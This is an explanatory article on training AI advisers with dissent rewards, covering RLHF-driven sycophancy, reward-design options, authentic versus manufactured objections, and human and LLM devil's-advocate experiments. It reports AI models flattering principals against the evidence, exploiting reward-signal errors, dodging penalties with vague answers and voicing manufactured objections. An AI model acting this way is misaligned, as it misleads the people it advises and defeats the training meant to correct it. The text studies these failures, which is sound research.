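# Rewarding AI advisers for dissent: devil's-advocate objectives and how they fail

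## What it means to reward an adviser for dissent

An AI adviser is a system, today usually a large language model, that a person or body, called its principal, consults before making a decision. Developers train most such models partly on people's approval of their answers, which tends to produce sycophancy, where the model agrees with users or flatters them against the evidence. One proposed remedy is a dissent reward, which is any part of the training objective that rewards the adviser for objecting, disagreeing or presenting the opposing case. The human precedent is the devil's advocate, a group member whose job is to argue against whatever the group favours.

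Governments already consult AI advisers. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* reported in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the United Arab Emirates cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now lists it as an adviser on all federal, ministerial and government company boards. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) quotes the cabinet's secretary-general as saying that AI may inform decisions but that responsibility and authority remain human. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, uses ChatGPT less formally. Thanh Danh's *AI in government?* (2025) reports that in August 2025 he described often turning to it for a second opinion, with questions such as "should we think the complete opposite?"

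Suppose a prime minister plans to abolish a fuel subsidy in November and compensate poor households with a cash payment. The payment will go out through the tax register, which omits a third of those households. She asks her government's AI adviser whether the plan is ready to announce. The adviser could call the plan bold and responsible and propose a schedule for the announcement, or it could point out that a third of poor households will face the winter with more expensive fuel and no payment. Its developers trained it on ratings from the ministers and senior officials it advises, who have tended to rate encouraging answers slightly higher, so it gives her the schedule.

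### Why ratings favour agreement

Nobody has to intend this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of the training loop, which goes by the name of reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores each response, and an update to the model makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Since people cannot score millions of responses by hand, developers usually ask them to compare pairs of answers and then fit a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer people would prefer. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

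P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

No step in this loop checks whether the tax register covers the households. If raters favour agreement, the reward model learns that bias, and later training can amplify it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the size of the effect from a standard idealisation. In this idealisation, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

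Suppose the prime minister's adviser gives the encouraging answer half the time before training, and raters prefer that answer in 60 comparisons out of 100. A 60–40 split corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of the encouraging answer by 1.5 to the power β. With β at 1, the adviser encourages 60% of the time, just as often as the raters preferred it. With β at 5, it encourages 88% of the time, so training has turned the raters' mild preference into a much stronger one. The result also depends on the starting point. If the untrained model gives the encouraging answer only 1% of the time, training with β at 5 raises that to about 7%.

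Whether light training increases agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer, so a majority in favor of agreement is not quite enough. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60–40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is plainly false and they reject it 99 times in 100. The average then tips slightly against agreement, and light training reduces it. Ratings can correct an adviser that endorses obvious nonsense, but they do much worse with flaws that raters overlook, such as a gap in a tax register.

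Why raters lean towards agreement is less settled. They may find the supportive answer kinder, or they may share the user's mistake and reward the answer that matches their own view. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause has the most effect when the person who writes the prompt also rates the response, because the same mistaken belief then shapes both the question and the rating. That is the situation in the prime minister's office. It also means that the adviser need not favour any policy. If the leader of the opposition asked whether to keep the subsidy, it would encourage that too. Leaders are badly placed to notice. TechTarget observes that senior executives already hear little disagreement from staff, and that the wording of their own prompts sways the chatbot further.

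In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. Its post about the update acknowledges that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Stanford University (2026) reported in March that, by default, AI advice still did not tell people they were wrong.

What has happened to the adviser is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe it as a model learning to exploit systematic errors in the reward signal, and they list sycophancy as one result. Detecting it takes a second measurement that the training does not use. Kenton and colleagues therefore work with mathematics problems, where they can compare the verdicts that set the reward with the known answers and see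 whether the two diverge. The prime minister has no known answers to check the adviser's advice against. A reward for dissent changes which answers score well, but an adviser can learn to hack it too, because it is still a measured reward.

### Forms of dissent reward

The simplest design is a flat bonus, which gives the adviser a fixed reward, on top of its ratings, for each objection in its answer. The developers need only a program that recognises objections, so the bonus is easy to run. But the bonus is the same for a complaint about the plan's title as for pointing out the hole in the register.

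Developers can instead require a counterargument in every answer and give the lowest score to any answer without one. Additional objections then earn no extra reward. But when a plan is sound, an adviser under this rule can't make a concession, meaning a statement that it finds no material fault. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, uses a version that requires the counterargument but doesn't reward it. The model answers a question and must then argue against its own answer, even when that answer looks right.

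The reward can also depend on a judge, the person or model whose verdict determines it during training. In Google DeepMind's design, one player proposes a solution, a critic argues against it, and a judge model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The critic receives 1 − r, where r is the share of votes in the solution's favour, so six favourable votes give it 0.25 and two give it 0.75. This discourages irrelevant objections, since a complaint about the plan's title will persuade few judges. But the reward still depends on the judge's belief that there is an error, even when there isn't one.

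The opposite approach is to penalize agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. It subtracts λ from the score of any answer that endorses the user's position when that position is false. If there is one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, λ equals the gap between their scores. For the prime minister's adviser, λ is 0.41, which brings the encouraging answer back from 88% to its original 50%. The penalty therefore undoes the damage from the ratings but doesn't make the adviser more critical than it was before training.

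This proposal depends heavily on penalising agreement only with false positions, which is hard because somebody has to know during training which positions are false. Without that restriction, the penalty also falls on agreement with good plans. Only differences between scores affect the outcome of training, so a penalty of 0.41 on every answer that agrees has the same effect as a bonus of 0.41 on every answer that does not. The developers also need a way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues, whose penalty is still theoretical, warn that any such detector will have trouble telling neutrality from soft endorsement and that a model may learn to exploit its errors. An adviser could avoid the penalty by giving vague answers, which would help the prime minister no more than praise did.

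Finally, developers can reward an objection only when it proves correct. Of these rewards, this one is closest to its purpose, but it also demands the most from developers, who must find out whether each objection was right. In mathematics, they can use an answer key. For documents, they can plant errors and see whether the adviser finds them. A real policy offers neither check, and if the prime minister heeds the warning and drops the plan, nobody ever learns whether the payments would have failed. Abbasloo and Cheng use a closely related reward. After their model argues against its own answer, it must rule on the argument, and it earns a reward when the ruling agrees with the answer key. Rejecting a bad objection therefore earns the same reward as accepting a good one.

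### Instruction and reward

These designs all differ from telling a model to argue the other side. Kristersson's question about thinking the complete opposite is an instruction. He knows he gave it, and it affects only his conversation. A reward changes the model itself during training, so its effects also appear in conversations where nobody asked for opposition.

An adviser's instructions and its reward can conflict. Kenton and colleagues wrote two instructions for their critic, one telling it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, the other telling it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The reward was 1 − r under both, so a critic given the first instruction was told to be fair but rewarded for winning.

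A dissent reward can also affect whether an adviser is honest. In the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, from performative assertions, which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's views. Counterarguments that a user has asked for are performative, so writing them breaks no norm of honesty. But a dissent reward can remove this shared knowledge. A prime minister who has never heard of the reward will take the adviser's objection to her plan as its considered view.

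### Authentic and assigned dissent in a machine

A person's dissent is authentic if they voice it because their own assessment supports it, and assigned if they voice it because a role, an instruction or a reward requires it. Applying this distinction to a language model seems to require a theory of machine belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test of honesty, offers a workable substitute. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to lie, provided that the answer stays consistent across related questions. The researchers ask the question neutrally several times, ask it again in a situation that rewards a falsehood, and compare the answers. If the neutral answers contradict one another, they record no belief.

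MASK covers settled facts, but an adviser mostly assesses risks, so the test has to be extended from true-or-false answers to probabilities. An evaluator gives the model the plan with all its annexes, in a setting where objecting is not rewarded, and asks how likely the payment is to miss a large share of poor households. The evaluator then looks at what the model tells the prime minister in its role as adviser. The dissent counts as authentic if the objection matches the probability the model gave in the unrewarded setting. That probability can be low. If a model puts the risk of a dam failing at 5%, then "There is perhaps one chance in twenty that this dam fails" is authentic dissent and well worth hearing.

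The test measures only honesty. A model may sincerely overrate a risk, and its objection will then be authentic but wrong. A model assigned to play devil's advocate can also pass, since it sometimes argues for what it would have concluded anyway. A harder problem is that training changes the whole model, so a reward for objecting might also raise the probabilities it gives in the neutral setting, and its exaggerated objections would then pass. Evaluators can partly guard against this by putting the neutral question to a copy of the model from before the training and by checking the probabilities against what actually happened.

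An objection that fails the test is manufactured, meaning that the adviser's own assessment of the case does not support it. Suppose the prime minister has repaired her register, and the adviser, when asked neutrally, puts the chance of large gaps at 2%. If it still warns her that many households will probably go unpaid, the warning is manufactured.

A ritual objection is one that the adviser raises regardless of the case. "The plan may underestimate the difficulties of implementation" is an example if the adviser says it about every plan. The objection may well be true, and the model may assign it a high probability in the neutral setting, so it can easily pass the test for authentic dissent. But the prime minister learns nothing from it, because she would have heard it about a flawless plan too. Detecting a ritual objection requires looking across many cases, including sound ones, whereas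 a single conversation can be enough to detect a manufactured objection if the neutral probability is available for comparison.

Any trial of a dissent reward therefore needs to test two things. The first is whether the listener takes the objection seriously. A prime minister who knows that her adviser is rewarded for objecting has a reason to discount its objections. Psychologists were already comparing appointed devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in experiments on human groups in 2001. The second is whether the objection still carries information after training, so that hearing it should change her estimate of the plan. An adviser can pass one test and fail the other. The prime minister may ignore it when it finds the hole in the register because finding holes is its job, or she may take seriously a warning that it would have given about any plan.

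## Experiments on assigned and authentic dissenters in human groups

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested one. The case for appointing one assumes that a good argument works equally well no matter who makes it or why. If so, a group could get the benefits of disagreement without the ill feeling by assigning someone to disagree. Testing this assumption requires keeping the arguments fixed and changing only what listeners believe about the person making them, which Nemeth and her students did in two experiments published in 2001.

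### The compensation case

The earlier experiment began in 1998 and appeared in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*. Nemeth describes it herself in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat four to a table, behind partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing one of eight bands rising in $75,000 steps to a top band of over $525,000. The researchers had tested the case beforehand and expected everyone to favour a low award, and all the participants did take positions below $150,000.

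The researchers had written all the messages on the screens in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the other three members shared her preference for a low award. In one condition the remaining member, person B, agreed as well. In the other two, B argued for a high award, using the same arguments in both. Participants in one of these conditions understood that this was B's own opinion, while those in the other understood that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

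Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Nemeth was more interested in how dissent changes the thinking of the people who hear it than in whether B won anyone over, since dissenters seldom do. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she told her interviewer, Schlitz, that in real juries the majority on the first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time. *Minority Influence Theory*, an overview of this research, holds that dissent makes people look for more information and consider more options even when the dissenter is wrong.

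The researchers therefore coded each thought by origin (the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read) and by direction (supporting her position or weighing both sides). People who believed B was sincere had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides evenly. People who believed B was playing a part had more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Nemeth concludes that they seemed to be "convincing themselves that they were right all along".

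For the prime minister with the fuel subsidy, that would be worse than a wasted meeting, because she would leave with the same plan and more reasons for it. But Nemeth's account compares the devil's advocate's listeners only with people who met sincere dissent, so it gives no grounds for thinking that an appointed critic is worse than none.

Person B's conviction was scripted, as were B's arguments, so the experiment measures what happens when listeners *believe* that a dissenter is sincere. The result would have been the same whatever the scriptwriter thought about compensation.

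### An advocate who believes the case

The participants in the compensation study did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, and perhaps they discounted her only for that reason. If so, an easy remedy would be to appoint someone known to agree with the objections. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*.

Groups of four again communicated by computer, this time discussing a management problem over eight rounds. The dissenter was an accomplice of the experimenters who typed the same prepared comments in every group. In the authentic condition, she presented them as her own opinion. In three other conditions, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the participants either did not know her own opinion, knew that she agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. Afterward, everyone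 wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored these for number and quality.

Participants who faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions than the others, and their solutions were more creative on a measure that combined number with quality. The three kinds of devil's advocate differed in whether listeners knew the advocate's true opinion and whether it matched the role, but these differences had no significant effect on any measure. Nemeth recalls that almost everyone had expected them to matter.

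So the gap remained even when participants knew that the assigned dissenter held the opinion being argued. This result is the most relevant to an AI adviser rewarded for dissent. Suppose the developers could prove to the prime minister that their adviser, when asked neutrally and with nothing to gain from objecting, also thinks the tax register is a serious problem. Its objection would then be authentic by any reasonable test. If she reacts as Nemeth's participants did, she will still give the objection less thought than the same words from an adviser without the reward.

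Nemeth reports which differences were significant but not how large they were, and an experiment like this one could miss a modest advantage for an advocate who believes her case. The safer reading is that having the advocate argue a position she held did not restore the full effect of sincere dissent, though it may have restored a little of it.

### Why listeners discount an assigned objection

The result seems strange because participants in the matching condition knew that the dissenter believed the position she argued, and they read the same arguments as everyone else. A listener who cared only about the arguments and the dissenter's beliefs had no reason to treat the two cases differently.

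Nemeth offers several explanations, which she acknowledges she arrived at after seeing the results. She suggests that role-playing weakens the link between what people say and what they think. Listeners who know that someone is acting don't have to wonder why an intelligent colleague disagrees with them, because the role explains the disagreement. This accounts well for the results when nobody knew the advocate's own opinion, but less well when everybody did.

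Another of Nemeth's explanations covers both. People playing a part will go on playing it whatever you reply, so you cannot persuade them to change their position. Listeners who cannot win the argument have little reason to engage with it, and might as well spend the time collecting points in favour of what they already think. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth puts more weight on the shock of disagreement. She says that finding out someone sees the matter quite differently is like "a smack on the head", which a role-player does not deliver.

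Authentic and assigned dissenters also differ in the courage they need. People like the devil's advocate technique because it spares the group any personal dislike. Someone who contradicts three colleagues without being asked risks being disliked, and the others can learn something from her willingness to take that risk. An appointed advocate has permission to disagree, so she risks much less. A person who objects unprompted also probably holds the view quite strongly, whereas one who holds it but speaks up only on request might hold it weakly. If so, it was partly rational for participants in the matching condition to discount the advocate's dissent.

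In Nemeth's design, the dissenter persisted for all eight rounds in every condition, which is evidence against persistence as a separate cause, although she often mentions it alongside courage. Listeners seem to have responded to persistence only when they could attribute it to conviction.

The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for designing AI advisers. Developers can build an adviser that concedes when given a good answer, which would help if the problem is that an assigned advocate cannot be persuaded. They may have no remedy if the problem is that the advocate risks nothing by dissenting.

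### Tests by other researchers

The closest independent test came from Germany. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies and asked each of them privately which option they preferred. They then formed 67 groups of three, some in which all the members favoured the same option and some in which one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate and others did not, which gives about 17 groups for each of the four combinations if the split was even.

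The outcome was the kind of information the groups sought. Groups that have settled on a favourite tend to seek material that supports it, and real disagreement among members prevented this more effectively than the devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the mechanism. A group that is sure of its choice sees little point in reading the case against it, and a genuine dissenter apparently reduces that certainty more than an appointed one.

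These dissenters believed what they argued, unlike those in Nemeth's experiments, but nobody controlled their arguments. Someone who actually prefers another option has probably thought about its merits, while a devil's advocate may have to make up arguments on the spot, so the real dissenters may have done better partly because they had more to say. Nemeth's design rules out that possibility. The two designs have opposite weaknesses but produced the same ranking, which makes the ranking more credible than either could alone.

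Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied a different failing: persisting with a losing course of action, or putting more into it. Participants first stated individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, and the researchers again formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. In some groups, one member also had to play devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate.

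This finding makes it harder to justify ranking assigned and authentic dissent and discarding the lower-ranked one. The role may make it easier for a member who already has doubts to keep voicing them, in which case assigning it would protect existing authentic dissent but could not substitute for missing dissent. The result reported in the abstract is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. Less escalation is also not always better, since some losing courses of action recover, and the paper discusses how rational the groups' behaviour was.

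Larger samples also support the benefit of sincere disagreement. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a personnel decision with four options. No member had enough information to identify the best option alone, so the group could find it only by pooling what its members knew. Disagreement before the discussion improved the decisions. The members differed in their own preferences, so the experiment supports the value of authentic dissent and has no bearing on assigned dissent.

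The finding that sincere dissent stimulates people more than assigned dissent is fairly well supported, by two separate groups of researchers using different tasks and outcomes. The claim that a devil's advocate entrenches her listeners is much less secure, because it rests on the compensation case. The finding about known, matching opinions matters a great deal for AI advisers, but it comes from a single experiment and deserves a direct replication with a large sample.

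### Where devil's advocates help

Management researchers had been testing devil's advocates for decades before Nemeth did, with mostly favourable results. They wanted to know how a company should examine a strategic plan, and they usually tested the devil's advocate alongside dialectical inquiry, a procedure in which the critic also presents a rival plan. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of such techniques in the fifty years after 1969. The laboratory experiments favour the devil's advocate, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry.

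In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the experimental results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who had not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk also report that earlier research showed both techniques to work better than having a group rely on an expert's advice with no built-in conflict.

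In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, which introduces a rival plan, with ordinary consensus-seeking. Fjermestad cites the experiment as evidence that both techniques can improve decisions. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reported a follow-up study of fast-track middle managers who used the procedures repeatedly. Groups using either technique made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, and the two techniques worked equally well. Members of these groups also reported rethinking their assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept the group's decision. Practice improved decisions and people's reactions to the procedures, and reduced the time they needed.

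Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation for the better decisions by comparing each group's recommendations and assumptions with those of its members working individually. Groups that used a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This suggests that members of consensus groups knew things that an agreeable discussion failed to bring out.

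Some of these experiments were small. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro divided 25 groups by both technique and the members' style of thinking. The devil's-advocate groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical-inquiry groups and took longer to write their plans. With so few groups, one or two unusual ones can shift such results. The wider literature is more reliable because many experiments have found results in the same direction.

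### How both findings can hold

Nemeth and the management researchers compared the devil's advocate with different alternatives. In the strategy experiments, the comparison group either sought agreement or received an expert's proposal without a critique, so the devil's advocate supplied objections that this group might never have heard. Nemeth deliberately removed this advantage by giving everyone who heard dissent the same arguments. Her experiments therefore measure how much of an objection's value is lost when the listener knows that someone assigned it, and they provide very little evidence about the value of hearing an objection in the first place.

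The experiments also measured success differently. Nemeth counted the thoughts and solutions that individuals wrote down after the discussion, while the management researchers assessed the quality of a finished plan and the assumptions behind it. A devil's advocate could fail on one measure and succeed on the other. Suppose the prime minister appoints an official as critic, and he points out the hole in the tax register. She may dismiss his objection as part of his job and feel even surer that abolishing the subsidy is right, but still improve her plan by having someone fix the register before November.

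The two sets of results still conflict somewhat. The managers in Schweiger's groups said they had re-examined their assumptions more than the consensus groups had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an assigned critic only makes people more committed to their existing views. This may be because the managers were describing their own thinking, whereas Nemeth's researchers coded what people had written, and because the managers were compared with groups that had no critic.

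The evidence suggests that a sincere dissenter is best, an appointed critic is second best, and neither is worst. None of these experiments compares the quality of final decisions across all three conditions, so this ranking is a plausible inference. If it holds, the prime minister should hear from anyone in her government who really opposes her plan before she appoints a critic. If nobody opposes it, she should probably appoint one, though she should expect to resent the process slightly.

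Hardly anyone in these experiments was in a prime minister's position. Fjermestad notes that the participants were mostly students and that the experiments left out leadership, which clearly plays a part in the field studies. Nemeth's participants were equals who had to reach agreement, whereas a prime minister can hear an adviser's objection and still do as she likes.

### What the role does to the advocate

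The problems so far have been with the listener, but arguing an assigned side may also bias the critic's own judgment (Spamann, 2020, *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*). If the prime minister takes her appointed critic aside after the meeting and asks what he honestly thinks of the plan, she therefore has reason to be wary of his answer.

Holger Spamann used a classroom exercise that involved 391 students at two leading American law schools over six semesters. The students argued a real insider-trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*, as if before the Supreme Court. In each group of three, one represented the government, one represented the defendant and one sat as a justice. They did not choose their roles. Most read about a thousand words on the case for 15 to 30 minutes and then argued it for ten. Immediately afterwards, the students were asked in an anonymous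 survey who they thought would win.

Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the justices. The true chances were the same for everybody, so the gap of 30 percentage points between the two sides (give or take 11) means that the role had distorted some students' judgement. This distortion took at most 40 minutes to develop, and the gap was almost the same size among students who had received their roles five days earlier.

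In the last two semesters, half the students first saw a message reminding them that they had been advocates and asking for their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer". The message had no detectable effect. The gap was 26 points among students who saw it and 31 among comparable students who did not, although the 26-point estimate is imprecise enough that the message might have helped somewhat. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 points is compatible with 70% of the students having no bias, so a particular advocate may well be unbiased.

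Unlike these lawyers, a devil's advocate often begins by agreeing with the majority, but his own arguments may still sway him. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) reports two studies in which people argued for positions they did not hold. They persuaded themselves more when speaking for a minority, as a devil's advocate usually does, than when speaking for a majority, although their arguments did not differ in number or kind.

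This complicates the distinction between assigned and authentic dissent. After an afternoon of attacking the subsidy plan, an official may sincerely believe that it will fail. His objection is then authentic, but both the evidence and his assigned role shaped his assessment. A dissent reward might shift a language model's neutral estimates in the same way. Spamann's students shifted in under an hour, with no reward beyond the exercise.

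Spamann cites two experiments in related settings in which a remedy removed the bias. In a 1997 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, people on opposite sides of a dispute wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. In a 2018 experiment, Mark Schweizer asked people for separate estimates of the probabilities that make up a judgement, then showed them what those estimates implied. Both remedies require people to do specific work against their own side, whereas Spamann's message only asked them to be fair. Neither experiment used lawyers or legal questions, so the remedies may not transfer.

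Timing might help too. Spamann's students argued first and predicted afterwards. He suggests that if they had looked at the case neutrally before the assignment, they might have formed more neutral expectations, and these might have lasted. The prime minister could easily apply this by asking the official for his estimate before she appoints him.

### What could carry over to a machine adviser

The content of the objection carries over most easily. Nobody can look up the right compensation for pain and suffering, so Nemeth's participants had little to go on except the arguments and their impression of the person making them. But the prime minister can have somebody check whether the tax register omits a third of poor households, and the answer will not depend on why the adviser raised it. An adviser whose objections are specific enough to verify should therefore lose less when people know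 it is rewarded for dissent, though Nemeth's experiments did not test this.

Not all of the gains in the management literature depended on having the critic in the room. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, an experiment on company strategy, some participants read the devil's advocate's critique and others watched it on videotape. A written critique of a plan is close to what a language model would produce.

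An assigned critic may help without persuading anyone. An essay in TIME in defence of devil's advocates argues that people strengthen their proposals in advance when they know criticism is coming. It describes how DBS, a Singaporean bank, shows a slide at random moments in its major meetings with a raccoon mascot called the Wreckoon, who holds a hammer, and a question such as "What could go wrong?" These objections are purely ritual, but they may still prompt someone to mention a problem they had been keeping to themselves, a benefit that doesn't require a trained model.

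Nemeth's point about the immovable role-player suggests a change developers could make. An adviser that must produce a counterargument in every answer is like Nemeth's devil's advocate, because nothing the prime minister says can make it concede. If the adviser may concede, and does so when she shows that the register has been repaired, her arguments can change its position. This should recover some of the lost effect if immovability is a large part of the problem. The adviser would have to concede on the evidence, since one that gives way to anyone who pushes has gone back to sycophancy.

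The closest substitute for a dissenter that Nemeth has found also requires people to work at arguing against their own position. She told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that requires a memo against each purchase after deciding to make it. Someone must spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. An AI adviser could draft such a memo in a minute, but the benefit Nemeth describes goes to the people who do the thinking. If the prime minister delegates the memo to the AI, she gets the text but may miss most of the benefit.

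Courage seems the part of human dissent least likely to carry over to AI advisers. A human dissenter risks her colleagues' goodwill, and perhaps her job, so listeners can infer how seriously she takes the matter. A language model has no comparable career to lose. If it objects for eight rounds, that may show only that its developers trained it to keep objecting. They could make it more persistent, but because it risks nothing by persisting, the prime minister would have little reason to take its persistence as a sign of conviction.

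The dissenters who seemed sincere in Nemeth's experiments were following a script, so their effect came entirely from what listeners believed about them. Developers could try to get the same effect by not telling the prime minister that they reward the adviser for objecting, but this would deceive her, and the effect would probably disappear once she found out. Until then, she would take a manufactured objection as seriously as an authentic one, which would increase the adviser's influence but make her decisions worse.

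A more honest approach would be to look for existing disagreement. Schulz-Hardt et al. found real dissenters by asking people what they thought before putting them into groups. The Catholic Church did something similar after 1983, when it abolished the post of devil's advocate, established in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. When it considered Mother Teresa, it invited testimony from Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called her a fraud long before the invitation. A government could likewise put its plan to several models, none of them rewarded for objecting, and give most attention to one that reaches a different view. This works only if the models differ enough to disagree and the prime minister regards a model as having a view of its own. Nemeth's participants could assume that person B had opinions. Researchers have begun giving language models the role of devil's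 advocate to test whether people assume the same of a machine.

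## Language models as devil's advocates in group decisions

The researchers in these experiments used general-purpose OpenAI models that had not been trained to dissent. They prompted the models to argue against something or, in one case, only to keep a discussion in order. The results therefore show how people respond to a machine assigned to dissent, but not how rewarding dissent would affect the machine.

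### Arguing against an algorithm or against people

An adviser can argue against the people it advises or against another system's recommendation. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared these two approaches with 350 people in 120 groups, which started with three members each. The groups read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw one from an algorithm called RiskComp and discussed both with the others before the group decided by majority vote. The researchers had deliberately excluded Black defendants with few earlier offences from RiskComp's training data. In tests, its predictions were correct for 66% of all defendants but only 48% of defendants like these. Earlier work had found that groups rely on algorithms too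 much, and the researchers wanted to know whether a devil's advocate would make people more careful.

In most groups, GPT-3.5-turbo joined as a devil's advocate, arguing against either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most members had started with. One version posted only three short criticisms at the start. The other followed the whole discussion. It checked whether each message analysed the case, then whether it supported the position it was arguing against, and objected only if both were true. When it was arguing against RiskComp, it therefore challenged members who agreed with the prediction but not those who doubted it.

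Of the four versions, only the interactive one that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points on a task that groups get right 60% of the time. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval runs from almost nothing (0.002) to twice the estimate, and with four versions tested, one might well reach significance by luck. Chiang and colleagues also found no significant fall in how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong.

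The advocates that argued against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. That result is more relevant to the prime minister, whose adviser would be arguing against her and her ministers. But the evidence for it is also weak, because only 17 groups had the interactive version and GPT-3.5-turbo argued much more crudely than the models available in 2026. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its arguments may not have been convincing enough, or that challenging the majority made members less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were indeed shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp.

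### An ally for someone who already disagrees

An official who knows about the hole in the tax register may keep quiet because the ministers who like the plan also decide on promotions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, recreated this situation with 48 people in 12 groups of four, where three members drew the role of senior and one the role of junior. The seniors expected a gift card worth 20,000 won. The junior expected one worth 15,000, plus another 5,000 if the seniors decided afterwards that the junior deserved it. Everyone received 20,000 in the end. Background notes steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards an ambitious one.

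Each group made two decisions, one about a promotion and one about a contractor. In one of the decisions, a devil's advocate built on GPT-4o joined the chat. About every eight messages, it posted a gentle counterargument to the emerging consensus, in the style of Socratic questioning. A separate program blocked any counterargument too similar to an earlier one.

The juniors gained most. On a seven-point scale, their satisfaction with how the group decided rose from 3.92 without the AI to 4.68 with it, and their satisfaction with the decision itself rose from 4.08 to 4.96. The seniors' ratings also rose, by 0.34 and 0.47 points, even though the AI was challenging their view. Psychological safety, roughly how free people feel to disagree, rose from 3.67 to 4.08 among the juniors, but there were only twelve of them, so the increase could easily be chance.

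The juniors seem to have valued not being the only ones who disagreed. One said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Lee and colleagues conclude that the AI worked mainly by changing the atmosphere and much less through the content of its arguments. This fits the finding from human groups that escalation fell when a devil's advocate joined a group that already had a real difference of opinion.

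The gains in satisfaction don't show that the groups made better decisions, because these tasks had no correct answer. *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, an anonymised manuscript about 96 people in 24 groups, reports that the final choice matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time. It does not independently confirm the gains in satisfaction, because its counterargument groups appear to be the same twelve groups that produced them. The evidence for this overlap is that the juniors' scores for psychological safety match to two decimal places.

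The manuscript adds a second system, which Lee's team had proposed in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025). The junior can send the AI a private message, which the AI rewords and posts as its own view. The seniors don't know this is possible. Lee's team expected the arrangement to make juniors feel safer, but the juniors' psychological safety averaged 3.17, compared with 4.25 without any AI, and they felt more marginalised. Many reported that the group had overlooked the argument they sent through the AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and another said that the AI's words carried less weight because it was not a person.

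Participants in Nemeth's experiments took a scripted objection to be sincere, whereas the seniors in this study thought a junior colleague's objection came from a machine. No group saw the same messages under the junior's name, so it is impossible to tell how much weight the objection lost by being attributed to a machine. The seniors might have ignored it even if they had known it was the junior's.

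### Whether groups decide better

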